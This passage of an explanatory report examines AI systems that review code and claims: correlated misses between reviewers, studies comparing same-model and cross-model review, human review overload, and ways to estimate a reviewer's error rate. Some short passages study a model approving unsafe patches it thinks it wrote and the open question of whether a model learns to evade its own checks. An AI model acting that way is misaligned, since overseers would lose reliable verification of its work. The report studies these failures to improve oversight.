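| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. Common causes of error include misread PDFs and databases that lack the cited work. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from only three documents.

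Nearly a third of the references in this test had something wrong with them, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem in practice, where invented references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025 about 0.39% of references on arXiv, a large site for research papers, were invented, or 39 in every 10,000. At the error rates in the table, RefChecker would catch about 38 of these and wrongly flag about 5,050 real references. Even a tool that wrongly flagged only 2% of real references would raise about 200 false alarms to find those 38. An editor would have to look up each flagged reference by hand before accusing an author of inventing it.

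## Does a second AI reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A second AI reviewer usually finds some problems that the first one missed, but fewer than it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. A reviewer that rewrites the code instead of only commenting on it can also break working programs.

### How much two reviewers miss together

Suppose one reviewer misses a share m1 of the defects and another misses a share m2. If their misses are independent, meaning the second reviewer is equally likely to miss a defect whether or not the first missed it, then a share m1 × m2 gets past both. For example, if each reviewer misses 60% of the defects, 36% get past both.

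In practice the misses tend to overlap. The correlation r measures this overlap. It is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for two reviewers that miss exactly the same defects. The general formula is:

share missed by both = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, a reviewer's results have a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). The correlation is the joint miss rate minus m1 × m2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. When both reviewers miss 60%, that product is 0.24, which gives these results:

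| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated simply because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 30% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 90%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, both reviewers miss 9% of the easy defects and 81% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, which gives a correlation of 0.375. A measured correlation therefore does not prove that similar training gave two models the same blind spots.

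In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the reviewer missed 67 of the 100 serious defects. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same error rates and treats a change as flagged if either one flags it. If their errors were independent, both would miss 45 defects, the share of clean verdicts that are wrong would fall from 7.3% to about 5.2%, and the number of sound changes flagged would rise from 45 to about 88. If their misses and false alarms each had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 56 defects, about 6.3% of clean verdicts would be wrong, and about 66 sound changes would be flagged.

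### Claude and GPT-5.4 on the same 150 errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran 900 review sessions with Claude and three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

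In the main comparison, every reviewer started a fresh session and saw only the text, not the conversation that had produced it.

| Two reviews | Seeded errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The last pair covers only 145 errors because one session failed. The mixed pair found 82 of those 145, six more than the two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could be due to chance.

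One of the GPT-5.4 reviews found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. So the mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair mainly because GPT-5.4 reviewed these texts better, not because it was a different model.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the number of errors found by only two, from 85 to 87 (58.0%).

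Which model did better also depended on the material. Claude had the highest F1 on the programs, but on the tutorials every set-up with an outside model beat every set-up with Claude. In 136 of their 1,995 false alarms, the outside models seem to have flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent, perhaps because they had not learned about it in training.

The experiment has serious limits. Song is the only author, and the paper has not been through peer review. Most of the Claude reviews exist only as transcribed records without the original output, so nobody can verify them. Song excluded one run of a different Claude set-up because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

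A program matched each review to the errors it had found by comparing line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The keywords were mostly Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The number of errors Claude found also varied a lot between runs, from 29 to 56. Depending on the runs, Claude pairs found 30.0–42.7% of the errors and mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7%. Both headline figures are at the top of these ranges.

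Song also reanalyzed published results from older models on another benchmark. There, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model, and the difference could easily be zero. The evidence that a second AI review finds additional errors is fairly good, but the evidence that it has to come from a different model is weak.

### Why different models miss the same things

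Other studies find that models' errors overlap. The four tools in the c-CRAB benchmark tended to miss the same problems. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that the errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated, so the overlap may not go away as models improve.

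Mistakes can also look more varied than they are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that different models wrote for the same problems. For one problem, the programs had to find which values on a grid were connected. Several failed different tests for the same reason. They used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, so they could not tell different layouts apart. The study concerns models as programmers, and some were small and old. Still, a model that would make a mistake when writing a program may well overlook it when reviewing one.

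Sometimes reviewers miss a problem because the material they share does not contain the necessary information. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, four of five models found none of the performance bugs, such as a program that sends a separate database query for every item in a list, and the fifth found 4.5%. How much harm such code does depends on how much data the program will handle, which a diff rarely shows. Adding a sixth model would probably not have helped much, but telling the first five how large the database was might have. (The study included only 16 samples with such bugs, and one of its authors works for a company with its own code reviewer.)

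### When the reviewer rewrites the program

In some workflows, the second model changes the code itself. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming problems, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running on GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program. Then either the same model or the other one read the problem and the program and returned a final version, without running any code. Hidden tests checked whether that version was correct.

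| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Codex wrote 33 programs that failed. Claude fixed 26 of them and Codex fixed 21, so a model can repair many of its own mistakes. But when Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 of the 106 that worked and repaired only three of the ten that failed.

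In one of these cases, Claude correctly computed the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. In another, Codex broke its own program by deleting a check that looked unnecessary but was needed for an unusual input. Xiang and colleagues noticed that harmful reviews tended to discard a working design, while helpful ones usually repaired one detail, but they did not measure how often this happened.

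The instructions probably made the damage worse. The reviewer always had to return a complete program, and the prompt asked it to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs. It could return the original unchanged, but it had no separate step for deciding whether a change was needed. A reviewer that only comments can't break the code by itself, and a programmer who runs the tests may notice when a rewrite has made the program worse.

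Not all the fixes corrected faulty logic. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading the program. The harm Codex did to Claude's programs is also only just statistically significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.046.

Claude alone did slightly better than Codex followed by Claude, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44). On these problems, a team that can use either model would do better to let Claude write the program and skip the review. But the problems are short and self-contained, so the result may not carry over to changes in a large project.

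*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with newer models and real projects. The researchers collected 212 pull requests that had each introduced a bug, which was fixed a median of 88 days later. Coding agents received the original task with no hint about the bug. They then reviewed their work with the review command built into Claude Code or Codex and fixed any problems they found. The table shows how often they solved the original task, and how often they did so and also avoided the bug.

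| Model | Task solved, before review | Task solved, after review | Solved without the later bug, before review | Solved without the later bug, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 68% | 25% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 70% | 18% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 57% | 17% | 18% |

With self-review, Claude Opus 5 avoided more of the later bugs but solved fewer of the original tasks. Whether this is a good trade depends on which failures the project's tests would catch. Someone will probably notice a failure in the original task soon, while most of the later bugs had been in the project for months.

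Telling GPT-5.6 Sol in the first prompt to consider unusual cases helped more than a review at the end. With that prompt, it solved 83% of the tasks, and 32% of the time it also avoided the later bug. The same prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

### One model as author and reviewer

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% were followed by a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people.

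OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by its own model. The gap is small, but these percentages measure how often people act on comments, not how many bugs the reviewer misses. People may also give Codex different tasks from the ones they do themselves, or care less about polishing the result.

OpenAI's test on known bugs is more relevant and less reassuring. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as it was given less computing power. This could be because a model tends to overlook its own mistakes, or because Codex avoided the obvious bugs while writing and left subtler ones that any reviewer would struggle to find. OpenAI could separate these explanations by having another company's model review the same code. Trębacz and colleagues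 acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measure of whether the model learns to evade its own checks.

A model can recognize some of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had models write programs for security-sensitive tasks, then used a mathematical solver to find inputs that would make the programs fail. A typical program reserved memory for n numbers without checking whether n was large enough to overflow the size calculation. They gave 89 programs with proven vulnerabilities back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognized 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large.

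This was easier than ordinary code review because the models were told to look for security problems. Blain and Noiseux also report no test on programs without vulnerabilities, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100% too. The models are now old, and the researchers founded the company whose analysis system supplied the proofs. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't detect its own errors at all.

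It may help to hide from the reviewer that it wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that in one setting a model was five times more likely to approve an unsafe patch presented as its own earlier work than the same patch in a fresh context. In Song's experiment, Claude's F1 was only 1.5 percentage points higher in a fresh session than in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting a new session is so easy that it is probably worth doing anyway.

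### Can a reviewer compare code only with itself?

Zietsman (2026) argues that adding AI reviewers is circular unless they have an external specification, a statement of what the code is supposed to do. Without one, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Zietsman recommends first writing executable specifications, which are concrete examples that a program can test, such as "given a $30 order and two $20 discount codes, the total is $0". AI reviewers would then look mainly for problems of structure and design that such examples can't capture.

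Part of this argument is that a pair of models with similar training misses almost as much as either model alone. In the formula above, this means a correlation close to 1. The correlation between Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment was far lower, at 0.31, so Zietsman's claim seems too strong for models from different companies.

Zietsman's own small tests also give mixed support. In the first, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a loop that stopped one step too early, and caught every bug in all five runs, even though it had no specification. The second used bugs that violated the conventions of a particular field. Claude always caught three of them, including a tax calculation that ignored tax brackets. It never caught a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two dates, because the code was a reasonable way to do something slightly different.

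The third test gave five more bugs of this kind to four AI reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer caught the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundaries of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
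| Check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex missed the same bugs, so their correlation here was 1. Adding Gemini would have caught the fuel bug, which swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. Claude missed this bug in all five runs, each time describing the swapped times as the official rule. No combination of the four reviewers would have caught the diagnosis bug, which allowed an external cause, such as a fall, to be recorded as a patient's main diagnosis. Medical coding guidelines forbid this.

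Executable specifications caught all 15 bugs in the three tests, but that was almost guaranteed, because each specification targeted a bug its author already knew. A real team would have to think of the right example before anyone had seen the bug.

The tests suggest a narrower version of the argument. A reviewer compares code with what its model learned in training and with the names, comments and pull request description. From these it can recognize that a shop's total should never fall below zero, or that a program should not write past the end of its memory, but it can't tell whether this particular shop lets customers combine two discount codes. If only the shop's policy answers that question, ten reviewers without the policy are likely to miss the same mistake.

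One sentence may be enough to supply the missing rule. In Zietsman's second test, the descriptions inside the functions originally stated the conventions, and they had to be removed because Claude could compare the code with them. OpenAI's test of custom rules is consistent with this, as reviewers with written rules reported far more of the required findings.

Patel and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence that the main difficulty is knowing what to look for. Given a description of the later bug, five models fixed it 91% of the time on average. Without the description, they solved the original task and avoided the bug only 20% of the time. In one case, a library began reading a stream of values twice, although some streams can be read only once. A one-line change to store the values would have prevented the bug, but all eleven models in the full test missed it. The comparison somewhat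 exaggerates how much a specification helps, because a bug report describes a problem somebody has already found.

Written requirements alone don't make a reviewer reliable. The models Jin and Chen tested had the requirements and still rejected many correct programs. They invented some requirements, and they misread real ones in about 12% of these false alarms. An executable specification avoids this problem because a program runs the example and compares the result.

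*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also found that ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, were poor judges of whether an implementation was right. Each model reviewed wrong and correct implementations of the same requests. The four Claude models and three others accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Depending on the model, reviewers judged both implementations correctly in only 4–19% of the pairs. They might have done better with more information, but newer models alone did not solve the problem.

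If an AI system also writes the specification, the specification may contain the same mistake as the code. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two incorrect AI-written specifications had the same wrong meaning. When both were in the same formal language, this happened in about 25% of cases on one set of programming tasks and 10% on another. Writing them in two different languages reduced these rates to 22% and 6%. Agreement between two such specifications is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that they are correct.

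## Who checks the AI reviewer in deployed pipelines?

In most pipelines, a person is supposed to check the AI reviewer by reading its comments and the work it judged. But human code reviewers now have far more to read, and at one company that researchers studied closely, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code. Exam boards, newspapers and software companies have documented other checks, but most of these expose false alarms better than missed errors.

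### Twice the work for each human reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

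The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more developers were active. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People still reviewed more code in total than before. If the starting percentages held in early 2025, every 100 pull requests from that time correspond roughly to these numbers:

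| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and gave about twice as many approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so a careful reading would have taken longer.

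Given these percentages, between 16% and 32% of pull requests had an AI review but no human review. Late in the period, the company began automatically approving some pull requests after AI review, which made the AI reviewer's clean verdict the final decision for those pull requests.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but both measures could easily miss defects that take longer to surface. In the collection of real bugs that Patel and colleagues used, the median bug survived for 88 days, so a two-week window would have missed more than half of them.

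The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its reviewers may have been under more pressure than those at a typical firm.

### Who pays for the extra reviewing?

Anthropic described the same limit in June 2026, saying that human code review constrains its work now that Claude writes so much of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If review takes a fifth of the time needed for a change, even instant coding makes the whole process at most five times faster.

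*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written largely by AI. Since these became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests that needed review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

The survey answers are impressions, and reviewers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The researchers collected nearly 3,900 email addresses, also advertised the survey on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses. Still, the answers agree with the records from the company that He and colleagues studied.

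Rahman and colleagues argue that AI makes a change easier to write but not necessarily easier to judge. An AI-written pull request can have a polished description and pass its tests, yet leave the reviewer unsure why the project needs the change, whether anyone has tried it properly and who will maintain it. They call this missing information "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the work that the author skipped.

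The respondents were willing to spend time on AI-written code if the change was limited in scope and well explained, and if a person would answer questions and take responsibility for it after the merge.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to put in more effort than usual. At the company with the doubled target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code.

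Some projects have responded with rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study which found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy on AI contributions. About three quarters of these policies required human involvement, though a project can have such a rule without recording what the human did.

### Pull requests without a human review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, about 23% had reviews only from AI, and the remaining 16% or so had a recorded review by a person.

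It would be easy to conclude that people wave AI-written code through. But in projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed the two at almost the same rate:

| | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with or without AI | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |

The lower figure for the whole collection therefore probably has more to do with the projects than with who wrote the code. He and colleagues found something similar at their company, where AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests.

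The human reviews did differ in content. People left about 43 review comments per 100 AI-written pull requests in these projects, compared with 74 per 100 human-written ones. Both counts include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Of the human comments on AI-written pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction is involved in the change but has not necessarily judged the code.

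When a pull request has no recorded review, the developer who asked the agent for the change may still have read it carefully before merging it. But she isn't an independent reviewer, because she may still hold a mistaken assumption that shaped her request. If she forgot, when instructing the agent, that customers can combine discount codes, she may well forget it again when she reads the code.

The AI reviewer may not be independent either. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent began a review of AI-written code, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

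### When a clean verdict replaces a reading

Over-reliance means trusting a verdict more than its accuracy justifies. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety instead of one layer of defense. The harm depends on how much less carefully people read the code after a clean review.

In the earlier example, a company reviews 1,000 code changes, 100 of which contain a serious defect, and its AI reviewer catches 33 of these. Suppose human reviewers working alone would catch 40 of the 100, and would catch the same share of the defects the AI misses. Suppose also that programmers fix everything the AI correctly flags.

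| Arrangement | Caught by AI | Caught by people | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| AI, and people read as carefully as before | 33 | 27 | 40 |
| AI, and people catch half as many of the defects it missed | 33 | 13 | 54 |
| AI, and people skip every change with a clean verdict | 33 | 0 | 67 |

The AI reviewer helps even if people become much less careful. The company ends up worse off than without AI only if people catch fewer than about one in ten of the defects the AI missed. But a company that automatically approves every change in which the AI finds no defects is below that level, because nobody reads those changes.

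The real margin is probably narrower. Defects the AI misses are likely to be harder to find than average, so people might catch fewer than 40% of them even when reading with full attention.

He et al. cite older automation research on people's tendency to over-trust a machine when they cannot keep up with what they supervise. Their own data can't show whether this happened, because reviewers with twice as many pull requests to handle would have had to cut back somewhere even if they distrusted the AI completely.

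An experiment could separate over-reliance from overwork by giving reviewers the same code and the same time, and showing a randomly chosen half a mistaken clean verdict. If that half found fewer defects, the verdict would be the cause. The study by He, Duma, Zhong and their colleagues covered ordinary work, where reviewers who see a clean verdict may also be busier or have easier code to review.

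### What human reviewers gain

AI reviewers can also point out problems that people would have overlooked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct and 93.5% had good supporting evidence. An editor would have to weed out the nearly one in five that were incorrect, but most of the points would be worth having.

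A human and an AI reviewer overlapped on 5.1% of their points, not much more than the 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel with one AI reviewer would therefore raise almost as wide a range of criticisms as an all-human panel. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had discussed, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. The researchers recommend adding AI reviewers to a human panel rather than replacing it.

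These figures compare finished reviews. A human reviewer who reads the AI's review before writing her own might follow up its best points, but she might also stop looking for anything else. An editor could avoid this by asking for her review first and showing her the AI's afterwards.

In code review, people and AI also tend to comment on different things. More than 95% of the AI comments that Zhong and colleagues studied were about code defects or improvements. Human reviewers also asked why the author had made a change, discussed tests and shared knowledge about the project. An AI reviewer that handles routine defects could give people more time for these discussions, if they still look at the pull request.

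### Newsrooms that require a human check

Newspapers show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a required check took place. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated.

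The researchers then examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only five articles disclosed any use of AI. Ninety-one of the newspapers had no public policy on AI, two banned it and seven allowed it. All seven required reporters to verify AI output, but Russell and colleagues could not establish whether reporters consistently did so.

Oregon Live published one of the clearer disclosures, telling readers that AI had drafted a weather report from National Weather Service data. Most articles include no such disclosure, and a published article looks the same whether or not an editor checked it.

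Some errors suggest that nobody checked the text carefully. In one article that Pangram classified as AI-generated, a newspaper describing its own history claimed to appear in print five days a week. It appeared twice a week, and anyone in the newsroom could have pointed out the mistake. In another article that Pangram classified as AI-generated, most of the quotations from a board of commissioners' meeting did not match the transcript.

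The audit itself relies on an AI system, Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Pangram's reported false alarm rate on news is about 0.001%, which would mean about two false alarms in the whole collection. But when the researchers gave a rival detector 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI-generated, it classified 108 as human-written. The two programs treat articles of mixed authorship differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Still, the two newspapers that ban AI may not have broken their own rules.

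Russell and colleagues studied news written by AI, but the same problem would arise if a newspaper used an AI claim checker under a similar internal rule. Readers would know that someone should have confirmed the verdict, but not whether anyone did.

### Which checks are documented?

An operator can check an AI reviewer in several ways besides having a person review each verdict. The table gives documented examples, some from operators and some from outside researchers. The researchers' examples are not evidence that operators run the same checks.

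| Check | Code | Grades | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People examine a sample that includes clean verdicts | Trębacz and colleagues describe no such check at OpenAI | In Massachusetts, people also mark 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 | On X, raters do not see the posts that AI systems decide to leave without a note |
| Seeded errors | Research: Song tested models on texts with 150 planted errors | Research: Deng and colleagues submitted answers that contained no work | Research: Yao and colleagues had models write false news stories |
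| Tests of a new model or version | CodeRabbit tests new models on labeled bugs | Texas evaluated its engine on the spring 2024 exams | X tests new AI systems before they can publish notes |
| Record of the evidence | Anthropic's customers can require a cited line of code for each claim about behavior | Some graders give a separate score for each criterion | Notes on X link to sources |
| Independent measurement | Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist on known bugs | Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders | Full Fact tested chatbots on claims in the news |
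| Route of appeal | Programmers can dismiss a comment | Texas school districts can ask for human rescoring | Raters can reject a note on X |

Companies may check their AI reviewers without saying so publicly. OpenAI, for example, could reread a sample of unflagged code changes every week and keep the results private, perhaps because they would reveal bugs in its own products. Only the company's engineers would then know how often a clean verdict is wrong. Such a check is of little use to customers, who need a published result or a test of their own before they can rely on clean verdicts.

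OpenAI's published test covers only confirmed problems, and some of its reference labels may also be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues mention that using the reviewer inside the company exposed inconsistencies in evaluation data that OpenAI had previously trusted.

#### New versions

Operators have a reason to test a new model before switching to it, since they want to know whether it is better. Customers need the result too, because an error rate measured on the old model may not apply to the new one. Customers may not know the model has changed, since companies don't always say which version an app uses, as Full Fact found with chatbots.

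Independent tests have the same problem, because the company may have replaced the model by the time researchers publish their results.

#### The evidence behind a verdict

A link or a cited line of code lets a reader check a problem that the reviewer reported, but it does not show where else the reviewer looked. When the reviewer finds no problems, a more useful record would list the files it opened, the tests it ran and anything it could not access. With such a list, the programmer at the online shop could see that the reviewer had read the discount function but never opened the checkout code, so she would know to read the checkout code herself.

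A record of a grade is useful when it shows which part of the answer earned or lost each point. A score for each criterion is less informative, especially when the scores do not explain the overall grade, as Feuer and colleagues found with Arena-Hard.

#### Who can appeal?

Hardly anyone appeals when an AI reviewer finds no problems in code, just as schools in Texas have little reason to query a mark that is too high. The programmer is happy with the result, and the customers who run into a bug the reviewer missed don't know that a review took place.

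A submission can also influence the AI reviewing it, so testing the reviewer only on straightforward submissions may make it look more reliable than it is.

### A company's own models as raters

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude leads, and noted that its own models made the ratings.

The result may still be right. A model can read many more research records than a panel of people would have time for, and it might underrate Claude's part as easily as overrate it. But readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether they are too high or too low. They would also need to know how often people with no stake in the result would give the same work the same rating.

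If the raters made the same kind of error every month, the level would be wrong but the trend might still be roughly right. The trend would be less reliable if a newer model had taken over the rating partway through, or if researchers had begun to describe their work differently. Anthropic could check whether a change of rater affected the trend by having one model re-rate the work from every month.

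Anthropic could survey its researchers instead, but their answers might be unreliable too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR cited its own earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

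## How can an AI reviewer's error rate be measured and corrected for?

An operator can estimate what a reviewer misses by giving it work with known errors, or by having people reread a random sample of the work it passed. An operator who knows the reviewer's error rates can use a formula to correct its average scores. But the correction can make a comparison between two systems worse if the reviewer judges one more accurately than the other. Tests, proofs and exact quotations avoid this problem because they don't depend on another opinion, though none of them checks everything.

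### Planting errors

Suppose the company with 1,000 code changes plants 50 errors in copies of old changes, and its reviewer finds 17. The estimated recall is 17/50, or 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 48%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. Halving the interval's width would take about 200 planted errors.

The interval allows for chance but not for differences between seeded and real errors. Suppose 25 of the seeded errors are slips visible in the changed lines, such as a loop that stops too early, and the reviewer finds 15 of them. The other 25 break one of the shop's rules, such as a ban on combining discount codes, and the reviewer finds two. If only a fifth of real errors are slips, recall on real errors would be about 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 8%, or 18%. The company would get a better estimate by recording recall for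 each type of error and weighting the types by how common they are in its bug reports. The weights will be rough because bug reports leave out bugs nobody has noticed.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) based the seeded errors in *DeepFact* on real ones. They studied how well people and AI systems check deep research reports, long reports that an AI system writes after searching the web. They sorted the mistakes in these reports into failures of collection (such as an invented reference), analysis (such as reversed cause and effect) and generalization (such as a missing qualifier), then altered real sentences to introduce mistakes of these kinds. Verifying an unaltered claim can take hours, but the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong.

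The test set contained 143 claims hidden among ordinary sentences. Of these, 120 had been altered and the other 23 had been confirmed as true, so that a reviewer could not get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A reviewer that rejected all 143 would still have been right 84% of the time, so it is safer to report recall and false alarms separately than to combine them into one accuracy figure.

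### Auditing clean verdicts

Seeded errors test a reviewer only on problems that somebody thought of. An audit can find others. The company randomly selects changes in which the reviewer found no problems and has people examine them closely. If programmers chose which changes to audit, verification bias would affect the result.

If the auditors examine 300 clean verdicts and find no errors, the share of clean verdicts that are wrong is probably below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 without an error would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A common shortcut for this 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases audited. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 audits without an error, which few companies could afford.

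In the example, 7.3% of the 922 clean verdicts are wrong, so perfect auditors would find about 22 errors in a sample of 300. Scaling that rate up to all 922 gives an estimate of about 67 missed defects. The reviewer caught 33 of the estimated 100 defects, so its estimated recall is 33%, or between about 25% and 40% allowing for chance.

These calculations assume that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 40%, they will find about nine errors instead of 22, and the company will overestimate recall at about 54%. An audit of 300 cases that finds nothing would then show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%.

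Auditors could well be this fallible. The specialists whom Huang and colleagues recruited had published in the fields they were checking, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

A company can test its auditors the same way, by planting errors among the clean verdicts. If the auditors find half of the planted errors, the company can estimate the total number of real errors by doubling the number the auditors found, again assuming that planted and real errors are about equally hard to spot.

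### Correcting a biased grader

A grader that makes mistakes also distorts average scores. The size of the distortion depends on two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader marks correct.
- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong.

(In the earlier medical example, sensitivity meant recall, because the test was looking for disease. Here the grader is looking for correct answers, so low specificity means that it lets many wrong ones through.)

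The answers that a grader marks correct include most of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

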